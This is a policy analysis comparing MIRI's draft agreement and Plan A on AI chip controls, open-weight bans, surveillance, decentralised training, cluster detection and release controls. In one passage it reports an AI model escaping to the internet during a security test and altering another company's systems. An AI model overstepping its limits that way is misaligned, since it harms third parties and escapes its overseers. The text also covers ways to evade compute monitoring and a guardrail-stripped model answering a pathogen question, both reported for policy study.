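Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, nobody would hunt down existing ones, so people could keep every model released by then. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects it might not change much. The latest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts companies would give models away if training one cost $10 billion.

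Plan A calls for open algorithms instead of open weights. A company could keep a model's weights private but would have to publish the research behind it, so that any other company with enough chips could build something comparable. Plan A projects that, as a result, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Customers who distrusted one provider could go to another.

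Alexander is less confident about this than the planners are. He warns that a government could adopt the ban on open weights but drop the open-algorithms rule, and that the US government could press foreign companies to block American users. In either case, people would lose the independence that open weights give them and get little in return.

### Publishing algorithms or suppressing them

MIRI would suppress research so that home computers never become dangerous, whereas Plan A's open-algorithms rule would make much of that research public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this a fatal weakness. The commenter argued that if researchers kept sharing ideas, someone would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on giant clusters would not prevent that.

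One reply was that a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computation. Another was that Plan A does include serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in forbidding researchers to discuss certain ideas, but thought this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The author was open to a stricter version if it had political support and there was a way to limit that harm.

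Plan A relies mainly on a deadline to protect against dangerous AI spreading to small machines. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, neither country can trust the deal, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Some cheap measures could slow the trend toward smaller hardware, but stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The planners would rather use the time to make AI safe, and finish within a decade or two.

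Both plans therefore rest on the judgement that the world should never reach the point where home computers have to be monitored. MIRI's plan tries to postpone that point for as long as necessary, which burdens researchers. Plan A burdens research less, but it has to succeed before home computers become powerful enough to require monitoring, and it has no good fallback if the safety work takes longer.

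### A tax or a redesign for consumer chips

The part of Plan A that reaches ordinary devices responds to the possibility, raised by Howard, that people could pool home computers to train a powerful model. Alexander thinks this is far from practical. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he writes that the largest successful training run spread across different places reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialized AI chips. The planners estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

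The estimate could become less reassuring if an AI-driven economic boom led factories to make far more consumer hardware. If production were heading for about twice its current level, the planners would consider having governments cap production and let companies trade permits, or require chip makers to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Governments could also combine the two measures by capping only the chips that had not been redesigned. At present growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s.

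The cap would feel like a tax to buyers. Alexander stresses that people would not need a licence for a laptop and could keep the ones they have. A redesigned chip would block a task without reporting it, so it would not be surveillance either, but it would still limit what people can do with machines they own. The planners' figure of 5–10% is based on roughly today's methods. More efficient training would bring the date forward even if chip production did not increase.

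Alexander compares Plan A's controls with American rules for Xanax and Adderall, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. He says those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a dystopia. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chip makers to vet their customers and to make sure that those customers vetted their own. He says he heard no complaints about this from the people who now object to Plan A.

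The medicine comparison is awkward because the system for tracking medicines records individuals as well as factories. As Alexander describes it, a pharmacy enters each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A's chip register would cover only companies and data centres, so his defence that officials would not inspect private computers holds for the plan as he describes it. It applies less to the privacy of people who use AI in those data centres.

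### Surveillance in the data centre

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from the planners' expectation that the whole economy will come to run on AI. Under Plan A, almost all of that AI would run in monitored data centres, and governments could read the unencrypted traffic through taps on the optical cables. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer. People would use AI to run businesses and plan political campaigns, so governments could read that traffic too.

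Plan A does include a privacy measure called zero data retention, which means that a provider does not store what users ask or what the AI answers. The critic calls its guarantees thin and cites the worldwide caps in the plan:

| Type of service | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if all caps are reached |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100 thousand | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
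| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The smallest cap allows one H100-equivalent for roughly 80,000 people. It would cover more than 0.0001% of personal conversations, because most computing in such an economy would presumably go to industrial work rather than chats. But the critic adds that only comparatively weak models could run with full privacy. Also, no mechanism makes either government honour the privacy rule. The planners work out in detail how to stop a country from cheating on the chip deal, but a government could drop the privacy rule and keep everything else.

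Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the dangers of surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they used it. He added that a government that broke its privacy promises would be a problem under those alternatives too. He also wrote that Plan A would still work acceptably without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of zero-retention computing. He asked whether those changes would satisfy the critic.

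That is a large concession, because the ban is the only part of Plan A that directly limits which new models people can run at home. When another reader said that without the ban terrorists would engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that the defences in the scenario, such as protection against biological attack, would prevent the worst outcomes for long enough.

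Other readers asked how much Plan A would change, since the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with hosted models, and few people run their own. Alexander similarly recalls that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user's violent posts to the police. The company's leaders decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Alexander notes that Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, which would end this kind of monitoring. However, the critic's caps limit how far the plan would go.

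One reader pointed out that the government can currently compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to lie to the company about its reasons to get others. Under Plan A, taps would already be in the data centres, so officials could get conversations without persuading or deceiving anyone.

The critic thinks that local models protect even people who never use them. If enough people run AI privately, doing so doesn't look suspicious, and everyone else can switch if they need to. The same argument is often made for strong encryption. Small companies also benefit, because they can run open models on their own servers or sell private access to others. But the critic sees only a low chance that local open-weight models will remain available through a period of very rapid AI progress, whatever happens to Plan A.

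The loss would be greater under Plan A than under MIRI's draft. MIRI's draft would freeze the frontier for everyone, so models on home computers would not fall further behind hosted ones. Under Plan A, hosted AI would advance to the level of the best human experts while home users kept the models of 2030. They could avoid the monitored data centres only by accepting much weaker AI, and each year they would be more tempted to use the data centres.

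The following table compares what each plan would require, using Alexander's account for most of Plan A.

| Who | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Let the coalition track every new AI chip; obey export controls | Register, accept inspections and sell only to licensed customers; possibly cap or redesign consumer chips |
| Data centres | Accept monitoring if they hold more than 16 H100-equivalents; get approval for training above 10²² FLOP; never exceed 10²⁴ | Register, meet strict security rules, admit auditors from both countries and disclose the size of training runs |
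| Researchers | Stop work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification; give interviews to inspectors | Publish the research behind new models; accept limits on some new algorithms |
| Private owners | Keep existing models; hold no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility | Keep open-weight models released before the ban, with no new ones afterwards; possibly pay a tax on new devices |

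## How long can control of large clusters do the work?

MIRI's draft and Plan A can exempt home computers only while training a dangerous model takes a large cluster. Three developments are making large clusters less necessary. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires, new training methods let chips in different places train one model together, and users can get better results from a finished model by running it for longer. How soon ordinary computers become a concern depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve.

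### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end of that range, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024 (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). At the high end, the same reduction would take seven months.

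A gaming card a fifth as fast as an H100, running at half its peak speed, does about 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a year it does

10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

If a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the requirement has to fall by a factor of about 320 before the card can do the job in a year. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

ln(320) ÷ ln(*r*)

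The table gives the wait for this card and for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. The training run would then take another year.

| Computation required today | Machine | Wait at 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | One gaming card | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Sixteen H100s | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
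| 10²⁶ FLOP | One gaming card | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Sixteen H100s | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

The rows for 10²⁶ FLOP are the better guide to danger. People can already download models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model dangerous enough to justify a halt would presumably take much more at today's efficiency. Each further factor of ten in training compute adds about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest.

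The calculation counts operations and ignores memory, which is probably its biggest weakness. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store proposed changes and running averages as well as the weights. A card with 32 GB therefore has room for about two billion parameters, while a run of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would normally train a model with about five billion. There are ways to train a larger model on the same card, but they slow training down.

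The rate may also differ for small machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work showing that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large training runs. A gain that a company measures on a giant cluster may be smaller on a hobbyist's machine. But the table also assumes that the card never improves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would cut the first wait from 5.2 years to 4.2. AI systems that do AI research could shorten all these waits.

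Large companies benefit from better algorithms too, so the owner of a gaming graphics card would stay far behind them. That gap helps if the danger depends on having better AI than everyone else, as it might in cyberattacks on well-defended targets. It helps much less if a fixed level of skill is enough to cause harm, such as the skill to make a pathogen with no vaccine.

### Training across many sites

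In ordinary training, groups of chips process different pieces of text and, after every step, share the changes they have computed for the model's weights. Data centres have very fast links for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

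A method called DiLoCo avoids most of the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing anything. Developers can also round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes. Pluralis Research, a company, splits the model across machines so that a gaming card with little memory can contribute. These methods waste some computation. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computation. By naive extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre. Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically feasible, and that gathering enough chips would be harder.

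How easily a regulator can oversee training spread across several sites depends on who runs them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training coordinated by a single organisation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from training by many independent contributors, as with the model INTELLECT-1. Large companies have a good reason to use several sites, because they could then draw electricity from several regional grids, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains. These companies would still be easy to find, whereas a network of volunteers has no single operator to inspect.

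The largest volunteer-style training runs at the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, volunteer-style runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer-style networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

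They don't need to catch up to undermine a low threshold. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed it would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft bans training in

10²⁴ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 13 days. About 110 of the sixteen-chip clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could together match Templar's speed. The draft would restrict further research on such methods, but developers have already published the main ones.

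Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. They could also ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles a training run, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Scanning traffic would not require installing anything on anyone's computer, but it would cover customers who aren't suspected of anything, and Barnett warns that competent adversaries might evade it.

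### Could home computers join in?

Jeremy Howard's example of pooled home computers is Folding@home. At its peak, the network could do 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to Epoch AI. Over 100 days, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training run for GPT-4. But volunteers' computers could work on protein simulations largely independently, whereas computers that train a model must keep exchanging results.

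*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that slow communication and small memories make a consumer chip much less useful for training than its raw speed suggests. Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers allows for this sort of inefficiency, but it assumes roughly today's training methods. If the computation needed for the same capability fell by a factor of three each year, the share of devices needed would fall to between 0.02% and 0.04% after five years. That is still a million or more of the world's several billion phones and computers, and recruiting their owners would be hard to keep secret.

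Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect a large-scale attempt to pool consumer hardware. They are more worried about gaming cards becoming useful for such runs. They write that this would cause major problems for verification, and that attempts to reduce the risk could cause major problems for privacy. They also say governments might need to monitor personal laptops if small models became catastrophically dangerous to run, but they do not work out how governments would do this.

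### Running a model for longer

A model can often do better if it reasons at greater length or makes many attempts, which researchers call inference scaling. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

On a laptop that produces 50 tokens a second, 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about five and a half hours. Making many attempts works best when the results are easy to check. A program can immediately test whether an attack on a piece of software succeeds, but someone trying to make a pathogen would need a laboratory to check each attempt. Repeated attempts also fail if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

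This weakens any rule based on a model's training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or make repeated attempts. If those figures held for a dangerous capability, the wait until a gaming card could train a model with it would fall from 9.4 years to 5.2 at the slowest rate in the table.

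Scaling up inference still takes hardware. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, the user might need a cluster that inspectors already monitor. A hobbyist can leave a laptop running overnight but cannot run 10,000 copies of a strong model on it at once.

### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

As training runs shrink, inspectors would become unable to find unregistered clusters long before a model could be trained on a gaming card. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small the runs could get before enforcement failed. It divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping registered chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips are registered, and finding chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain manageable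 as runs shrink, because chips come from only a few factories and inspectors can track each one from there. Finding hidden chips gets harder with every reduction in size.

They put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody tries to hide the facility. They base this mainly on cooling equipment, which satellites can see.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
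|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled plant beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The largest facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers make it stand out because few buildings that small have them. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Electricity records add some information, but a load of 100 kilowatts is typical of a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

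The figure of 10,000 is based on one public study, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Detection can therefore work at 10 megawatts, but four misses are weak evidence of how small a facility a better method could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

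Deliberate concealment, by contrast, raises the size of cluster that could escape detection. The authors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Public data identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. The authors think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

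The online summary *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that standard, satellites could not enforce MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP even now. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at half speed does 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would reach the threshold in less than two and a half days. In a year it could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because a state could probably hide twenty sites with 5,000 chips each and connect them for one run.

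A training run that now takes 100,000 chips would fit on 10,000, and take just as long, in about two years if algorithms improved threefold each year, the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest. The operator could also use 10,000 chips now and let the run take ten times as long. But 10,000 H100s are as fast as 50,000 of the gaming cards in the example. Shrinking the same run to one card would take about another ten years at the slowest rate and about two and a half at the fastest. Until then, the authorities would be searching for equipment rather than watching what people do on their laptops. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so we can't tell from their paper what would happen at the end of that period.

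### Once a dangerous model exists

These waiting times concern training, so they become irrelevant if somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model in a large data centre and the weights get out. Barnett thinks such a model would very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor, and that if its weights became public, preventing people from using it could be effectively impossible.

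Even a model that its developer never releases would create a lasting problem. Training places copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies as it runs. An insider could also copy the weights to an ordinary drive. The developer could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival country that none survived. Barnett says governments should at least monitor the developer's use of the model and watch for theft, but that even this may come too late if someone has already taken the weights. If the weights had reached only a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would have trouble confirming that they had.

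Existing tools for controlling inference would do little to control copies of models on private machines. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. But that finding rests on evidence from large commercial providers, and local use involves no provider.

Barnett classifies some losses of control as reversible and others as nearly permanent. A government could reduce AI companies' political influence or replace a monitoring system that someone had learned to fool, but undoing an algorithmic discovery or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they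 decide whether to halt anything. This is a reasonable case for preparing early, but it is little help in deciding how much freedom to give up for a danger that nobody can yet measure.

### Slowing the research or the chips

Supporters of a halt reply that societies could slow algorithmic research, chip progress or both before these trends reach home computers. Slowing research would cause the longer delay. For a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, with algorithms improving threefold and hardware 1.3-fold each year, the gaming card would reach it in 4.2 years. Freezing hardware alone extends this to 5.2 years, while freezing algorithms alone extends it to about 22.

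Algorithms are also harder to control. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But researchers need more computation to learn which ideas work at large scale, which makes serious projects easier to notice. He guesses that banning the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He expects legal penalties and social stigma to deter individuals and companies, and investment to shrink.

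Scher's list of 28 ways to prevent or detect forbidden research shows how enforcement might affect researchers. It includes rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, polygraphs, sting operations and government review of some papers before publication. Inspectors might also oversee monitoring software on the work devices of researchers and organisations that they consider high-risk. Such software, if compulsory, would be endpoint surveillance, because it would cover people whom nobody suspects of an offence. It would apply to perhaps tens of thousands of people, which is far short of monitoring every home computer, but a plan that relied on it would still involve some device surveillance. Scher presents these as options to investigate and says some may prove undesirable.

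AI could make these measures less effective. Scher notes that AI systems may soon do most AI research, and that small ones running on consumer hardware would be much harder to detect than human researchers. If such systems became good enough at research, monitoring human experts would no longer be a substitute for monitoring computers.

Restrictions on chips burden researchers less. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, one commenter prefers to restrict the supply of computation heavily, which would also slow algorithmic progress. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A would do nearly the opposite, allowing more computation while slowing algorithmic progress. Another commenter warns that if someone then discovered a much better algorithm, far more hardware would be available to run it.

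Controlling the supply of AI chips has drawbacks for local users. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Nobody would inspect a buyer's computer, but a small business or hospital that wanted to keep its data on its own server could lose that option. Regulators would also have to define an AI chip. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, found no technical definition that chip designers could not work around. It advised the US government to keep distinguishing data-centre chips from consumer chips for now. That distinction exempts gaming cards, but the exemption becomes riskier as the cards become more useful for training.

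## Can control of release and distribution make checks on devices unnecessary?

A government that cannot find every small cluster can still try to keep dangerous weights from reaching the public. It can test models before release, order websites to delete the files, forbid cloud companies to run the models and bar businesses from using them. None of these measures involves inspecting private computers, and together they could keep most people from using a model. But they don't remove copies that people already have, so if the goal is to prevent even one person from using a model, the government has to keep its weights from becoming public at all.

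### The American dispute of 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the US government later lifted its controls.

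Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order fits this argument, since it worked within hours because a single company ran the models. Nobody could have carried out a similar order for GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

In July the debate turned to Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Between those dates, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the press reported that the Trump administration was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and possibly an executive order on open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

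Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

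Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

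Amodei's critics suspect a commercial motive. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that Anthropic's proposals would take away what makes open models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), approves of Anthropic's idea of exempting less capable models but thinks AI companies should not set the threshold alone. The other side also has commercial interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models.

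By October the US government had not put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist or banned commercial use of their models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

### A gate before release

A rule on release can require developers to test a model and forbid them to publish one that fails. If the rule works, no dangerous copy exists outside the developer's own machines, so there is nothing to look for on home computers.

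It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss-120b, because that is the version an attacker would use. A common objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a case in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can still close an account or change the model.

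The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes those with open weights, which MacCarthy finds illogical. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, which would exempt the new model from review under the current policy. MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models and wants the government to ban any that fail. By contrast, *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, would allow the government to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

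Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A release rule therefore has to come with security against theft and limits on how many outsiders receive the weights.

### Taking knowledge out of the weights

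A developer might be able to publish a model safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Because this safeguard is part of the model file, it could limit misuse on private computers without any monitoring.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed. A small language model, trained on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the others to drop. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version didn't use the language model and dropped every document with two or more of the terms.

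The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests, but no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to bioweapons. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text broke one such safeguard, but had no effect on the filtered models.

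In absolute terms, the attack was small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A gaming card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 35 hours if it saved memory by training only a small add-on to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous data might be harder still to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

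The method also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. In the experiments, filtered models could answer questions using a relevant passage in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they did not test whether a frontier model could help someone in a laboratory.

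Later work is somewhat encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that made a model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model's performance then took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Some developers of biological AI already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, for example, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

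Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from what a model should know. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data removed little of its hacking ability, perhaps because hacking relies on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes filtering as hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but adds that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities, so a developer still has to test the filtered model before releasing it.

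### What websites can remove

Once a model is public, Hugging Face and other websites that host it can still delete it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Deleting a small share of models could therefore interrupt a lot of use.

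But a model's popularity is a poor measure of its danger. The median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as gpt-oss-120b. A removal order would also have to cover altered copies. Three groups that repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year. Rounding the weights changes the file, so a search for exact copies would miss these versions. The data also cover only Hugging Face, so they cannot show how many people would switch to another site or to BitTorrent.

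Image models made to depict real people provide a practical test of controls on distribution. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the website Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Many seemed intended for making sexual images. Among variants of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, 11% of those on Civitai depicted identifiable people, compared with 0.28% on Hugging Face. For variants of Flux, a newer model, the figures were 35% on Civitai and 14.5% on Hugging Face.

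Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rules dealt mainly with displayed images, so a model could stay up as long as its sample pictures were not explicit. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference between the sites, although Civitai also specialises in image models. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no such models there.

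The supply was also concentrated. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity models, and one had uploaded 975, so banning a few accounts could have removed a large share. But a replacement was easy to make, requiring as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. That is a large number, but far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Nobody knows how many people kept private copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists monitoring how people use released models as one of the field's open problems.

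### Cloud companies and business users

Governments can also restrict the largest models through cloud companies, which most users need because few people own hardware that can run such models. MacCarthy argues that people who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. This is true only of the largest models, because people can run smaller ones on a home computer and share them directly. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argued in June 2026 that a ban on hosting and corporate use would work even though individuals could still download the files.

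A cloud company that offers the model as a ready-made service can easily comply by withdrawing it. Compliance is harder when a customer rents an empty machine and uploads the weights, because the company would have to inspect the customer's files or monitor what the machine was doing. This would not involve checking computers in people's homes, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone who rents a cloud machine. The restriction would still not reach small models or foreign cloud companies.

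A ban on business use applies to organisations that are audited and can lose contracts. Congress was considering two narrower versions in October, according to Zhou. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would keep listed Chinese developers' models out of the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation, rounding or merging. Neither measure would require anyone to inspect a private computer, but an agency might have trouble telling which model a product contained and would often have to trust the seller.

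Mollick and Amodei can both be right about such bans, because they are considering different aims. A ban on hosting and corporate use could greatly reduce how much people use a model, and might give developers less reason to release the next one. It would do much less to stop a criminal who already had the model file and enough hardware to run it. The Open Source Initiative adds that start-ups would bear much of the burden, since many chose open models to keep their data on their own machines.

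### Fewer users or none

For many harms, a government can achieve most of its aim by reducing the number of users. If half as many people make sexual deepfakes, there will probably be many fewer victims. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which he says has greatly improved public safety around the world even though some criminals still get guns.

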